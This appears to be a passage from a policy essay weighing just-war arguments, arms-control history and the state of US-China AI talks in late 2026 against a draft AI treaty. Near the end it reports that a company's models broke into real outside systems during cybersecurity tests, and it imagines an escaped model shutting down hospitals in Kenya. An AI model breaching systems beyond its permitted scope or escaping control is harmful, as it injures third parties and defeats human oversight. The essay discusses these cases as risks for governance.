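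Buchanan's view also permits force in principle, since outsiders may sometimes fight to stop mass killing. But on his view the rights of the technicians and neighbours who die in the strike matter as well as the total, and most of them will have done nothing to lose those rights. The strike differs from a rescue like Vietnam's in Cambodia because nobody has yet killed anyone, and the people running the project may believe it is safe. It is closer to preventive war, which Buchanan would allow only with institutional safeguards against error.

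Thin justice gives the most specific guidance. A rule that lets any member attack on its own judgment undermines peace, so it passes Ratner's test only if basic rights require it and it disturbs peace as little as possible. A less disruptive version would require a vote before an attack, by a body that excludes both the accuser and the accused. A vote within a week looks feasible in most cases, despite the usual objection that voting takes too long. The draft already gives a country five days to answer an accusation and 24 hours to admit inspectors, and training a large model generally takes weeks or months. A narrower exception could allow an attack without a vote when a system is already out of control.

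Past strikes give mixed evidence. After the 1981 attack, Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the bombing helped cause it. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for their clause. But such attacks are among Iran's reasons for considering withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Data centres may be better targets than nuclear programmes, because they are hard to hide and a country that could not buy new chips would struggle to rebuild them. But if research continued and training became cheaper, a government that had lost one large site might spread its work over many small ones.

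The threat of force would also fall mainly on weaker countries, which have no seat on the council. Although the clause lets China bomb a data centre in Texas, China and the United States would be unlikely to attack each other because both have nuclear weapons and a war between them could become a world war. The UN's founders did not let the Security Council order a war against a permanent member for the same reason. Someone who puts peace first may accept the unequal risk, since attacking a weaker country is less likely to start a world war, but it gives weaker countries a strong reason to distrust the agreement.

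### Speed and the risk of defection

The case for starting with few parties is that every additional government can delay a treaty or ask for something in return. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in ten days to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of wider and more ambitious talks had stalled. More than a hundred states joined later. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and it is still not in force thirty years later.

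The 1963 nuclear test ban was agreed quickly partly because it still allowed underground tests, which were hard to detect. The arms race continued underground. France and China, which had most to lose from a ban at the time, refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the next year. If a single outsider could build superintelligence, even one such refusal could defeat an AI treaty. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had the same weakness. The two countries agreed to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and had done so by 1991. When the United States withdrew in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles.

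The main worry about unfair terms is that countries will leave once they are strong enough. The naval treaty of 1922 is a useful case because it was also negotiated quickly. Five powers meeting in Washington agreed in about three months to limit their largest warships, and they scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty allowed Japan 3 tons of battleships for every 5 tons it allowed the United States and Britain each. Many Japanese officers regarded this as an insult. Japan later demanded equality, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

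The ratio's part in Japan's departure is hard to judge. Japan had already seized Manchuria, and a government planning further conquests would have wanted a larger navy under any treaty. Still, the unequal terms helped supporters of leaving, who could present rearmament as a claim to equal treatment, as one would expect from Müller's work on diplomacy. However, the treaty limited a costly arms race for more than a decade, and Japan might have refused to sign if the talks had continued until everyone was satisfied.

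These cases support speed when a small group has nearly all of the technology and can extend the agreement before others catch up. The United States and China are close to that position in AI, since they have most of the computing power. But warships take years to build and are hard to hide, and Japan's rivals had two years' notice of its withdrawal. A country that left an AI treaty with a large stock of chips might need only months. Resentment is therefore more dangerous in an AI treaty than it was in a naval one, which gives even a peace-first negotiator a reason to offer fair terms early.

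### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but they have not agreed to limit training. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, The Next Web reported that no signed text had emerged and that the two governments had not publicly said what the "standard guardrails" in the account of the meeting would cover. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's official summary explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology.

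The governments made more progress in Washington in September, when they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. The American statement calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind and that the Chinese statement just says "AI".

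Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

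Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is a red line of sorts, and it goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not define a "major" operation, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. A person could approve hundreds of targets suggested by a machine, perhaps spending only a few seconds on each, and still be involved in every decision. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies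 rent abroad.

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Faster progress leaves governments less time to negotiate. Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, so a failure at one company can already harm people elsewhere without any government deciding to attack.

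Wider talks, including the UN's Global Dialogue, have produced less on these dangers. Campaigners set a deadline of the end of December for international red lines, and the two-country pledge made in Shenzhen is the closest the leading AI powers have come to meeting it. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes with a plan to reach it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel fits that first stage. Its stated purpose is close to a peace-first one: Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Both governments describe the channel as bilateral. If an American model escaped and began to shut down hospitals in Kenya, the United States could use the channel to warn China, but the arrangement would not entitle Kenya to a warning.
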